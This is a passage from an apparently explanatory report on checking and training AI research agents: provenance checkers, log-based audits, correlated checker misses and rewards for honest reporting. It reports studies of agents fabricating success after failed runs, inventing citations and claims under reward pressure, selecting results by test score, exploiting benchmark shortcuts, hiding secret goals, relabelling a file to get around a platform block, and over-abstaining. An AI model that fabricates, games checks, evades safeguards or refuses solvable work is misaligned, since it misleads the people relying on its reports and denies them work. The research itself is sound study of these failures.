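4. It repeats the search with ten slightly different values. It certifies the number only if the score is high enough and beats the score of all ten.

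One paper, for example, reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 in the results under a label with the same words and certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, a value that appeared 24 times in the files. The best match was a configuration setting, so the checker did not certify the result.

Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers the checker certified (92%) to the right result. But the checker certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and annotators could also trace 57% of the uncertified numbers in one sample and 72% in the other. A team that treated "not certified" as "false" would therefore reject more traceable numbers than untraceable ones.

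Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the evidence that the annotators had seen, and asked it to judge the same numbers.

| Check | Unsupported numbers stopped (of 53) | Supported numbers accepted (of 158) |
|---|---|---|
| Value appears in the files | 3 | 158 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34 | about 150 |
| Claim-to-evidence checker | 46 | 78 |

The language model is better than the checker at recognising sound numbers but worse at stopping misattributed ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify the numbers it can and using a model to sort the rest for human review.

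Of the 85 numbers certified here, 7 (about 8%) were unsupported, so even certified numbers would not meet a limit of 2% wrong values. That share depends on the agent as well as the checker, and about a quarter of the labelled numbers were unsupported before checking. If only 2% had been, and the checker performed as in the table, about 0.5% of the certified numbers would be wrong. The share of numbers the checker certifies also depends on the agent. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, but between 8% and 17% for seven of the other eight agents.

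### Reading the logs as well as the paper

A paper can be faulty even if every number in it is traceable. If an agent runs five experiments and reports only the best one, the paper looks the same as if the agent had run only that one.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much an auditor gains from seeing the work behind a paper. They used projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that write machine learning papers without human help. The audit covered four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing a metric, and selecting results by their test scores. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and inserted the rarer faults by hand. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every project.

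| What the auditor saw | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 47% | 44% | 51% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78% | 30% | 74% |

The auditor did no better than chance when it had only the paper. Access to the logs and code raised the share of selective reporting cases it caught from 32% to 67%, and its accuracy on data leakage from 46% to 80%.

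The selection can happen inside the software, where a user is unlikely to notice it. Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist v2 sets of five finished experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The system then chose that experiment in 49% of trials, up from 0% before the reversal. Shah presented the study at the World Conferences on Research Integrity in May 2026, according to Library Learning Space (2026).

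A false-alarm rate of 30% is a serious problem when most papers are sound. If 10 papers in 100 had a fault, the auditor would flag about 8 of them along with 27 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. It can help a person choose which papers to read first, but it isn't accurate enough to determine which ones to reject. The model is from 2025, and a current one would probably do better.

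Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code with every AI-generated paper, but they note that a log doesn't help with misconduct it didn't record.

### Pipelines that enforce provenance

Several developers have built pipelines that record provenance automatically and reject results without it. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, describes one that analyses X-ray data from black holes and other sources. A number can enter a report only if it appears in the user's request or in the recorded output of an approved analysis tool, or if the report gives its location in a cited paper. Agents can write new tools, but each must pass automatic tests and then a code review by a model from a different company. The agents cannot access the code that runs the checks.

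Zhou planted 65 defects in the tools, such as invented values and a reversed sign. The automatic tests caught 18 of them, and the reviewing model caught 46 of the other 47. The reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 changes with no planted defect. Zhou says most of those objections were about real weaknesses in the code or its tests, but the rejections still added time and expense. In three of ten trials with one coding model, the agents used up their five submissions and produced no tool.

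A reviewer this strict, with a catch rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 58%, does more harm than good if more than about 8% of the needless corrections break something. This follows from the formula with p = 0.95 and r = 0.9, as before.

The pipeline reproduced 14 published measurements of the black hole system Cygnus X-1, all within three standard errors. But all ten values related to the strength of the polarisation were lower than the published ones, and the pipeline reported this offset without explaining it. Zhou acknowledges that provenance shows where a number came from, not whether it is correct. The pipeline confirms only that a number appears somewhere in the cited output, so an agent could still take it from the wrong row.

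In one run with weaker models, an agent computed two of the 14 quantities outside the approved tools. Because provenance was enforced, the final report listed both as not measured.

*Research-Native by Construction* (2026), by the company IdeaHorizon, describes AFS, a platform that enforces the research plan. An experiment can't start until the agent has frozen a statement of what would count as an answer. Any later change needs a stated reason and leaves the old version in place. Software counts how many of the plan's commitments the results meet, and the agent that ran an experiment does not decide whether the hypothesis held.

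IdeaHorizon reports no benchmark, so nobody outside the company can tell how much these rules help. It does explain why the company dropped an earlier design, which checked each stage after it was finished and stopped runs that kept failing. In 324 records of agents' work, the company found 87 failed checks, only 11 of which the agents later passed. Some failures were probably false alarms, because the checks included crude rules such as a minimum number of citations. The platform now sends such findings to a reviewer and blocks forbidden actions before they happen.

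In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a system called ABE-Ralph on 30 attempts to reproduce machine learning research. The system turns a paper's method, data and comparisons into a written contract, then checks the results, the logic of the experiment and the structure of the code against it. The code ran successfully in 93% of the attempts, but only 13 of the 30 were free of shortcuts. The checks exposed these faults but did not prevent them. The most common, found in 16 attempts, was stopping early while claiming to have tested everything.

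Yu and colleagues also removed one check at a time. Without the check on the experiment's logic, the average score on their own quality scale fell by 5.5 points from 44.2. It fell by 1.6 points without the check on code structure and by 0.7 without the check on the numbers, though this last drop could be due to chance. Agents sometimes pass a check without doing the work it is meant to confirm, so a team should not rely on a single automatic test.

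### When checkers miss the same errors

Adding checkers helps less if they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If they miss errors independently, both miss the same 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But suppose half of each checker's misses are errors that fool both, such as a wrong value that looks plausible. Those errors make up 10% of the total, and the remaining misses, if independent, overlap on about another 1%. Together the two checkers then miss about 11% of errors, nearly three times as many as the independent pair.

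| Checkers | Errors all of them miss, if independent | Errors all of them miss, if half of each one's misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

Adding more checkers of the same kind can never reduce the remaining errors below 10%. Catching the rest requires a checker that uses different evidence or a different method.

Singh and Pawar's handoff checks used the same program three times, and the checks tended to miss the same errors. Based on their separate catch rates, the three together would have missed 10.6% of errors if their misses were independent, but they missed 23.1%. Different language models share fewer misses, though two that examined the same planted numbers still shared about twice as many as chance would produce.

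The errors of a program and a language model may overlap even less. In a subset of Alfaqeeh and colleagues' data with 35 unsupported numbers, the claim-to-evidence checker wrongly accepted 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly accepted 11. If their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly accept about 2 of these numbers, and they shared 1. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that they tend to make the same mistakes. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were traceable.

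The overlap is likely to be greatest when a model checks its own work. In Leni's spreadsheet test, 6 tasks were repaired with a separate checker, but only 2 when the model that had written the spreadsheet checked it instead. These were single runs, and the separate checker was specially trained for the job, so its independence may explain only part of the difference.

### The limits of human reviewers

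A human reviewer has different knowledge and can go back to the original trial papers, but can judge only what they see. The statisticians who approved most of the agents' belief-driven immigration analyses had not seen the 99 alternatives that each agent had discarded.

Reviewer time also limits how many errors can be caught. Checking all 800 values takes about 35 hours at the rate used earlier, 53 minutes for the 20 values in one study. A reviewer with ten hours can check about 225. If those values are chosen at random and the reviewer catches 75% of the errors in them, only 21% of all the errors are removed. If a program first picks out 225 values that contain 80% of the errors, the reviewer can remove 60% in the same ten hours.

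Careful reviewers are also inconsistent. One of Alfaqeeh and colleagues' annotators relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the original labels and matched them only 75% of the time. Every change was towards "wrong source", so the annotator had been too trusting at first.

Trust in the tool makes this worse. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research showing that people rely too much on automation that seems competent, and abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. A reviewer who reads 200 correct values for every wrong one has good reason to expect the next value to be correct, and may stop looking closely. A more accurate model could therefore lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of its errors.

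Peer review is also an unreliable final check. Luo and colleagues note that several papers generated by AI systems, with varying amounts of human help, passed peer review at AI conferences in 2025. Reviewers at these conferences usually judge the paper and sometimes the code, but seldom see the logs.

### A near-perfect check

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, the language of a proof assistant. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

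People need to confirm that the statement at the top is the Riemann hypothesis and that the checking program is sound. They can do this without reading all 17 million lines or knowing how often Claude went wrong along the way.

Suppose only one attempted proof in 1,000 is right. If the check accepts every correct proof and lets a wrong one through once in a billion times, about one accepted proof in a million is wrong, and the model's high error rate does little more than waste computing time. With an ordinary check, the model's error rate still matters a great deal. If the check catches 98% of wrong attempts, about as good as Zhou's code reviewer, about 95% of the accepted proofs are wrong.

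Most empirical research has no check like Lean. A program can check a formal proof from its text alone, because the conclusion must follow from the premises. It can't check a finding that walking lowers blood pressure from the study's files alone, because the finding also depends on the participants themselves, how well nurses measured them and why some dropped out. The most direct check is a new trial, which is slow, expensive and itself uncertain, since the usual design leaves a 20% chance of missing a real effect.

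Even when researchers don't know the right answer, they can test whether an analysis behaves as it should. Zhou's pipeline calls for checking whether a tool gives the same result twice, whether splitting the data changes the result, and whether the tool recovers a known signal from artificial data. Some computational studies allow a better check, which is to compare the results with an exact solution. In one AFS project, an unattended simulation study refuted its own hypothesis this way.

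Parts of a literature review have strong checks as well. Software can recalculate the pooled result from the extracted values or confirm that a cited paper exists, but it can't settle whether a trial that lost half its participants belongs in the review, or whether a fall of 3.8 points is enough to recommend a treatment to patients.

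## Training a model to report honestly before it is used

Recalculating the results cannot show whether a model picked the 12-week figures because the user hoped for a benefit. When no check can catch an error, it reaches the final report unless the model avoids or discloses it. Training can make both more likely, but it can also make them less likely, because common ways of scoring a model's answers reward a confident guess over an honest "I could not do it".

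### When bluffing pays

Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then scores 0.05 on average and admitting ignorance scores nothing, so guessing always pays. If a wrong answer costs k points instead, an answer that is right with probability p scores on average

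p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 4 above 80%. The penalty would have to be 49 to make a model leave blank every value it is less than 98% sure of. Even then, the rule works only to the extent that the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

The same arithmetic applies to overclaiming. Suppose an agent that has failed at its task can either admit it, for a score of 0, or claim success, for a score of 1 if the false claim goes undetected. If the grader catches false claims with probability c, admitting failure has the higher expected score only if the penalty for a caught claim exceeds (1 − c)/c. A grader that catches half of false claims needs a penalty above 1, and one that catches a fifth needs a penalty above 4. A grader that reads only the finished report may catch very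 few.

Agents' behaviour fits this account. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that coding agents fabricated success in 26% of their failed runs, and that the fabrication began when the run could no longer recover. Once a run reaches that point, the agent can earn the reward only by bluffing. The timing doesn't prove that training taught the behaviour, though. Smyth and colleagues cite work by Højmark and colleagues suggesting that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, sometimes at the expense of honesty.

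Training rewards agreement for a similar reason. If the grader is a person with a view, or a model trained to predict what such people prefer, an answer that agrees with that view is more likely to score well. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, reports that Qi and colleagues trained a model on 80 tasks with exploitable scoring and found reasoning aimed at pleasing the grader in 27% of episodes. On their standard audits, the model still scored as well for alignment as it had before the training.

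### What changes during post-training

In a preregistered study, Naboulsi tested whether post-training teaches models to invent references. This would be a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for, because a fabricated citation looks as good as a real one to a grader who doesn't look it up. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 saved versions of open-weight models from different stages of training.

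The fabrication rate was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations changed the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models, which have learned only to predict text. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

Naboulsi's more specific prediction, that post-training would raise fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, failed even with three more model versions included. Plain instruction-following could also explain the main result, since a post-trained model asked for sources tries to supply some. A simple preference model that used only surface features of citations, not whether the works existed, chose the post-trained output 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. A careless grader would therefore reward the behaviour,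 but Naboulsi acknowledges that proving the cause would require changing the reward during training.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models on a reward that left honesty out. A small model played the prosecutor in historical criminal trials and was allowed to use only the evidence on record. Its reward was almost entirely the change in another model's belief that the defendant was guilty. Against a juror who was hard to convince, the prosecutor invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six after 100 training steps. After training, it also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks it had not trained on. A research agent whose reward depends on convincing a reviewer has a similar incentive.

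### The payoff for an honest verdict

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) derived and tested a threshold for how large the reward for honesty must be. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and software can confirm the failure. No test can fully confirm the answer "correct", so the model is always rewarded for it, even when it is bluffing about a buggy program.

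Let b be the payment for "correct", r the payment for a confirmed bug, and p the probability that the model's evidence of a bug holds up. The bluff earns b and the honest attempt earns pr on average, so honesty should survive if

pr/b > 1

One of the code models gave valid evidence 73.5% of the time, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct". The same choice arises when a model reviews extracted values. The model can quickly say "this value is right", but verifying that is slow. A specific correction, such as "the table has 6.2, not 2.6", is easy to confirm. If both earn the same reward, training favours approving everything.

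No run above the threshold ended in wholesale bluffing across two programming models, several versions of a logic task, and a mathematics task. Below it, the outcome could depend on whether the model got better at finding evidence, which raises p, before bluffing crowded out the attempts it learns from. On a logic task with pr/b at 0.95, all four runs with a real checker recovered and gave the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the relevant problems. Four other runs received random rewards that had the same average at the start but did not reward improvement, and all four collapsed into bluffing.

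Too large a reward for the honest verdict also does harm. When pr/b was 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct and called the rest buggy. A reviewer trained this way would give a team many false alarms. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a large reward and reducing it once the model has improved. On a harder logic task, three runs on this schedule stayed at least 67% honest at a final ratio of 0.92, while runs trained at that ratio throughout ended at 47% or less.

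In one collapsed model, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could still tell true statements from false ones. Training had changed what the model reported more than what it could work out. All the models were small, and research seldom has a checker as exact as the ones in these experiments.

### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward, giving models 1 point for a correct answer to a factual question, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Here the penalty k from above is 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above 50%.

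The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a model gives five wrong answers and abstains three times, the average score is −0.625, so the abstentions, which score 0, become more likely. With the usual two-way reward, which gives −1 to anything but a correct answer, all eight would score the same and the model would learn nothing. If the model instead gives five right answers and one wrong one and abstains twice, the average is 0.5, so abstaining becomes less likely on questions it can answer.

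Wei, Yang and colleagues tested this on four sets of questions. The table gives the average results for Llama 3.1 8B when it was also given retrieved documents.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 59% |
| Two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 48% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 30% |

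The two-way reward produced the most right answers and almost eliminated "I don't know" responses. TruthRL's rate of wrong answers was 28.9 points lower, and its rate of right answers was 7.8 points lower. TruthRL is the better choice if a wrong answer does at least 27% as much harm as a right answer does good, which is true of most research tasks. But when TruthRL did answer, it was still wrong 30% of the time. A heavier penalty for wrong answers would reduce that share and lead to more abstaining.

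Cruder methods can make a model refuse far too often. One such method fine-tunes the model (trains it further on example answers) to say "I don't know" to questions it never got right in 256 attempts. When Qwen2.5 7B had no documents to consult, this cut wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3%, but also cut right answers from 22.7% to 9.8%. With TruthRL, the model answered 18.6% of questions correctly and 12.9% incorrectly. Bottman and Oblomkov found that rewarding a model for abstaining carries a similar risk. On school mathematics, a model that answered about 70% of problems correctly could stop answering altogether if the reward for "I don't know" was too high. It never did so when that reward was less than 70% of the reward for a right answer.

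In data extraction, abstaining means marking a value "not reported". This is the right response when a trial paper omits the number of dropouts, but one extraction study found that "not specified" was already the model's most common error. Too many blanks do only modest harm if someone follows them up. If 760 of the 800 values in the hypothetical review are in the papers and the model leaves 5% of those blank, a person has 38 values to find, which takes under two hours at the rate used earlier. People may never notice a number that the model made up. However, these results come from short factual questions and small models from 2024, and a research agent must also decide when to give up on an experiment that has run for hours.

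### Admitting a failure afterwards

A developer can train a model to report its errors as an alternative to preventing them. The direct method is to give the model a separate place to admit failures and shortcuts, and to reward honest admissions there. OpenAI's work on confessions (Joglekar and colleagues) takes this approach. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that such rewards can be effective, but adds two conditions. The developer must be able to define and score the admission reliably, and the model must still produce admissions some of the time, because training can't reinforce something the model never does.

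Fine-tuning on examples can produce that starting behaviour. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each, the model answered a factual question, rightly or wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They later gave both the original and fine-tuned models long tasks with a secret second goal and instructions to conceal it. When questioned, the original model denied having the goal, while the fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it and almost never confessed to a goal it didn't have.

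So a model trained to admit wrong answers to simple questions also admitted misbehaviour in very different tasks. The training did not reduce the misbehaviour, and the model pursued its secret goals about as successfully as before. In a pipeline, a model like this helps only if a person or program asks it a question such as "Did you run all ten repetitions?" before the next step uses its output. The training examples also included deliberate wrong answers, which can teach a model to make mistakes.

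Later training can undo this kind of honesty, and how much survives can depend on chance. Feng and colleagues started with small models that had learned from examples to report failed attempts at an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained one of these models further in 20 separate runs, rewarding it for solving the puzzle but not for reporting failure. The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they reported ranged from 26% to 90%. The differences could come from something as minor as how the computer rounded numbers during training. In the most extreme test, ten runs continued from the same saved state, and the resulting models reported between 11% and 88% of their failures.

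The use of a polite phrase varied just as much between runs when no rule governed it. When an explicit marker in the prompt determined whether the model should use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. This suggests that developers should specify exactly when a model must report a failure and reward it for doing so, rather than rely on a habit that doesn't affect the reward.

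Feng and colleagues also tried a penalty for drifting from the starting model, applied only to failed attempts. In the smaller models, this roughly halved the spread in admission rates but lowered puzzle scores. In a model with 7 billion parameters, false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, silence about a failure fell from 21% to 2%, and puzzle scores rose slightly. The study used controlled puzzles, and smaller tests with two other model families showed less variation. Still, someone who tests one trained version of a model can't assume that the next version will report failures equally well, even if its accuracy is the same.

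Penalising a model for what it admits can backfire. *hacktrace* (2026) trained a model on programming problems and penalised solutions if the model's self-report indicated cheating. The penalty made honest solutions rarer because the model sometimes stopped giving any solution. A developer who rewards admissions should therefore keep that reward separate from the task score, so that the model never receives less reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it.

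### Training against sycophancy

One method described earlier trains a model to answer a question under pressure as it would without it. For the walking review, a developer would write pairs of requests that differ only in whether the researcher states a belief, then train the model to give its answer to the neutral request in both cases. If the model follows the protocol and uses 24 weeks when the researcher states no belief, it should learn to do the same when the researcher says they are sure that walking works.

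Because the neutral answer is the target, this training would preserve any bias in it. In the immigration study, Claude Code's significant estimates already leaned one way under a neutral prompt. The training pairs must also distinguish what a user wants to find from information the user provides. A researcher who says "the protocol names 24 weeks" has given a reason to change the analysis, and a model that has learned to ignore users might disregard it. Training only against flattery could make a model too critical, since one model dismissed a real effect almost every time it was asked for harsh criticism.

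There is much less evidence on training models to avoid sycophancy than on training them to abstain. A wrong answer to a factual question is easy to score, but all 32 analyses in the walking example were defensible, so a grader can't identify sycophancy from a single answer. The grader would have to compare the model's choices across many pairs of runs in which the user expresses opposite beliefs, so each training example would require more computation.

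### Honesty results for current models

Developers now measure some of these failures. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's system cards, which describe a model's testing and risks, score "false completion claims" for the Claude 5 models. According to one card, Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from the agents it supervises without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work. Even so, models from both families often misreported incomplete file reviews in OverclaimBench.

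Tests of whole research projects show some progress. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each wrote more papers that passed every integrity criterion than its predecessor did. Neither comparison isolates the effect of honesty training, because the newer models were also more capable. The training experiments do isolate the effect of a reward, but on trivia, puzzles and short programs rather than whole research projects.

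### The case for training before use

If a step goes wrong with probability p and a check catches errors with probability c, the share of steps with an escaped error is

p(1 − c)

With an error rate of 2% and a catch rate of 80%, 0.4% of steps contain an escaped error. Halving the error rate reduces this to 0.2%, and so does raising the catch rate to 90%. In the invented review, either change cuts the expected number of wrong values in the final dataset from 3.2 to 1.6. But halving the error rate through training also means the model makes 8 errors instead of 16, so the team has fewer values to repair and fewer chances to damage something in the process.

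Halving the error rate p reduces escaped errors as much as raising the catch rate from c to (1 + c)/2. Leni's spreadsheet check, which catches 20% of errors, would have to catch 60% to give the same improvement, which may be hard to achieve. For a proof assistant, c is so close to 1 that halving the model's error rate adds almost nothing to reliability. Training therefore matters most where checks are weakest, as in choosing which trials to include or how to describe an uncertain result. If a step has no check, lowering p is the only way to reduce its escaped errors.

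The gains also compound along a pipeline. If each of ten steps has a 5% error rate and 80% of errors are caught and fixed, the chance that no error escapes is 0.99^10, or about 90%. Halving the error rate at every step raises it to about 95%. A more honest model may do better at every step, while a check at one handoff helps only with errors made before it.

Supporters of this view can cite a large study by Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. It covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, including molecular simulation, planning chemical syntheses and identifying unknown ions in a solution. The study tested three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B), each in two kinds of scaffold (the harness around a model).

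Ríos-García and colleagues estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability from separate questions, then built a statistical model to predict which tasks the agents would complete. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

These figures are weaker evidence for honesty training than they appear. They measure task success rather than truthful reporting, and they are shares of the explained variance, not of all the variation in outcomes. They also depend on the study's choice of three quite different models but only two simple scaffolds, neither of which traced numbers to their source or blocked unsupported claims. If the study had included a scaffold with strong checks, the scaffolds' share might have been much larger than 1.5%.

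Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents gathered evidence and then ignored it in 68% of the runs analysed, and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. They also let agents start from part of a successful earlier run. One or two good steps were enough to improve results on routine workflows, but on tasks that required testing hypotheses, agents needed nearly the whole solution. The researchers conclude that training must target reasoning itself. They did not train a model to test this, and of the three models they studied, one is from 2024 and two are from 2025.

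### Whether the fault lies in the surrounding software

*Research-Native by Construction*, IdeaHorizon's account of the AFS platform, takes the opposite position. The platform blocks forbidden actions instead of asking a model to avoid them. The paper describes three recurring failures, such as runs that reported completion without a finished manuscript, and says "None of these is a model deficiency." In one case, the software's design was at fault because it demanded a numerical test for a historical question that had no measurable quantity. The model invented a test, declaring that a 30-year gap would count against the hypothesis.

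But the model could have replied that no sensible threshold existed. In another AFS run, the platform would not freeze a manuscript, and the model saved the file again and labeled it as frozen. Better software can close that loophole, and the next one would be less dangerous if the model were less inclined to look for loopholes.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) gives stronger evidence for the software side. It tested agents whose tools had failed and found that they asserted a value they didn't have, or made up a reason for withholding it, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence that gave the agent a named way to report a failure cut this rate about tenfold, a reduction that few training methods promise for so little effort. The same sentence also worked in three other agent frameworks.

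That remedy works when the agent can tell that something failed. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that explicit refusals, such as a denied permission, mostly led to honest failure reports, while incomplete data that looked like a success led to fabrication. When faults persisted, agents that retried the failing call at most once fabricated 20.7% of the time, compared with 7.0% for those that retried at least three times. Most of the agents that fabricated had not responded to the failure. A search that returns 30 of 40 trials without an error message would also look like a success, and a developer can't write a failure message for a fault that the software doesn't detect.

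A second agent can catch some of the misreports that remain after training. In the two projects described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents working under a coordinating agent invented or misrepresented results five times. The coordinator was told to double-check their work and caught all five. Two projects are too few to estimate a catch rate, and the researchers could count only the misreports they found themselves.

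Adding agents does not always make the final report honest. When Smyth and colleagues required the main agent to delegate parts of a file review, the agents covered more of the files, but most of the reviews that were still incomplete misled the reader about how complete they were.

### How far instructions and logs help

A research team might get most of the benefit of training by asking the model to follow good scientific practice. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven agents on machine learning tasks that contained a tempting shortcut. In one task, records from the same source appeared in both the training data and the public test data. An agent could look up a source's earlier results instead of learning a general pattern, but its score would then drop sharply on new sources. In 57.1% of runs, agents submitted solutions that exploited a shortcut.

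A rule in the prompt against such shortcuts lowered the cheating rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more often with the rule. Failure to recognize invalid methods wasn't the main problem. About a third of the runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated contained explicit doubts about the method's validity, but the model submitted the result anyway.

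Logging looked more promising in a pilot on a different task, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a smaller model's score on a mathematics test. The agent cheated in two of three runs without an instruction to log its experiments and in none of three runs with it. This is very little evidence, because even if logging had no effect, two cheating runs out of six would both fall in the group without logging 20% of the time.

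This success did not carry over to the main benchmark, where every agent was told to keep a log and most runs still ended in cheating. Prasad and colleagues then asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it. The cheating rate was 56.3% with this reflection and 55.6% without it. Keeping a log doesn't seem to make agents more careful, but logs are still valuable because they help others find the problem. Auditors did much better with logs and code than with the paper alone.

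Removing pressure from a prompt can help more, as it did in SciIntegrity-Bench, where it reduced undisclosed fabrication. Yang and colleagues attribute the agents' failures there to a lack of training in honest refusal, but they did not test such training.

### Whether better models make honesty training unnecessary

A more capable model fails less often, so it has fewer failures to hide. *Into the Unknown* reports improvement from one generation of models to the next, which is consistent with this. A team with limited money might do better to wait for the next model than to train the current one to report honestly.

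However, models with similar ability can differ in honesty. Feng and colleagues' 20 models had similar success on the puzzle but admitted failure at very different rates. Harder work also creates new failures. If an improved model fails half as often and the team then assigns it tasks that are twice as likely to fail, it will have as many occasions to bluff as before. The case for waiting is strongest if the tasks stay fixed, as in routine screening or extraction.

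### Whether training transfers or hides the errors

Honesty training may work only on the tasks it covers. The admissions in *Spilling the Beans* transferred well, but they were answers to direct questions about goals stated in the model's own instructions. Recognising that a simulation has gone wrong without obvious signs is harder, and a model that has learned to write good failure reports may still miss the failure. Feng and colleagues found that checking an answer, starting a report and completing the admission are separable steps, and that the weakest step depends on the task.

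The persuasion study illustrates the difference between recognising a fabrication and avoiding it. As training for persuasion went on, the models became worse at recognising fabricated claims as unsupported. Wei, Desai and colleagues found that training a model to detect fabrications did not, alone, reliably make its arguments more honest. This is a good reason not to rely on detection training, but it is not evidence against rewarding honesty, because the best balance came from combining an instruction about acceptable arguments with training that used a small number of clean examples and a penalty for misleading tactics.

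The more serious worry is that training removes the obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones. If a model makes errors 2% of the time and later checks catch 80% of them, 0.4% of its outputs contain undetected errors. Halving the error rate leaves that figure unchanged if the checks then catch only 60% of the remaining errors. If the catch rate falls further, the trained model lets more errors through than the original did. This could happen if the grader used in training misses the same errors as the later checks, since the model would learn to avoid only the errors that both catch. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some checks out of training, and a team can measure it by comparing the catch rate for the old model's errors with the rate for the new model's.

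### A comparison that would settle the dispute

Most studies change either the model or the software around it. To settle the dispute, a study would have to vary each independently, using the same base model and tasks. The table uses invented rates of escaped errors to show how the results might look.

| | Basic software | Software with failure messages and provenance checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary post-training | 4% | 1% |
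| Added honesty training | 2% | between 0.5% and 1%, or higher |

In this example, the software checks help more than the training does. Whether the training is still worth adding depends on the result of using both, shown in the bottom-right cell. If training and checks act on errors independently, that result should be 0.5%. If training removes only errors that the checks would have caught anyway, it stays at 1%. A result above 1% would mean that training had made errors harder to catch.

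*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) is a possible starting point. Its 100 tasks simulate five kinds of failure, including missing attachments, failed code and out-of-date data, and its simulator can replay exactly the same failure for every model. Some prompts are neutral, and others add pressure, such as urgency or a request to conceal the failure. But the tasks make the missing evidence explicit, so the comparison would also need faults that look like success and choices a user could influence. It would also need tasks that a competent agent can finish, because otherwise a model that refused everything would look perfect.

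Each kind of training would need several runs, because Feng and colleagues' results show that a single run can be misleading. Some types of task should appear only in the final test, to measure transfer. The researchers would have to report escaped errors, the share of solvable tasks completed, the false-alarm rate and the cost. A research team that rents a closed model can compare the two columns on its own tasks, but comparing the rows requires training that only a developer or a group working with an open-weight model can do.

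## Testing for rare failures before and during use

A research team that rents a model can't retrain it, but can measure how often it fails on the team's own work. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes fault-finding, which uses hard or suspicious cases to uncover as many weaknesses as possible, from acceptance testing, which uses cases that resemble ordinary work to estimate how often the system will fail in use. A system with many weaknesses may still fail rarely. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM programs in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent about one failure every 50 years, whereas fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten over the same period.

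An acceptance test can follow these steps, which begin much as the FDA's procedure does:

1. Fix the context of use, including the model version, prompt, tools and human oversight.
2. Name the failures that count and how serious each one is.
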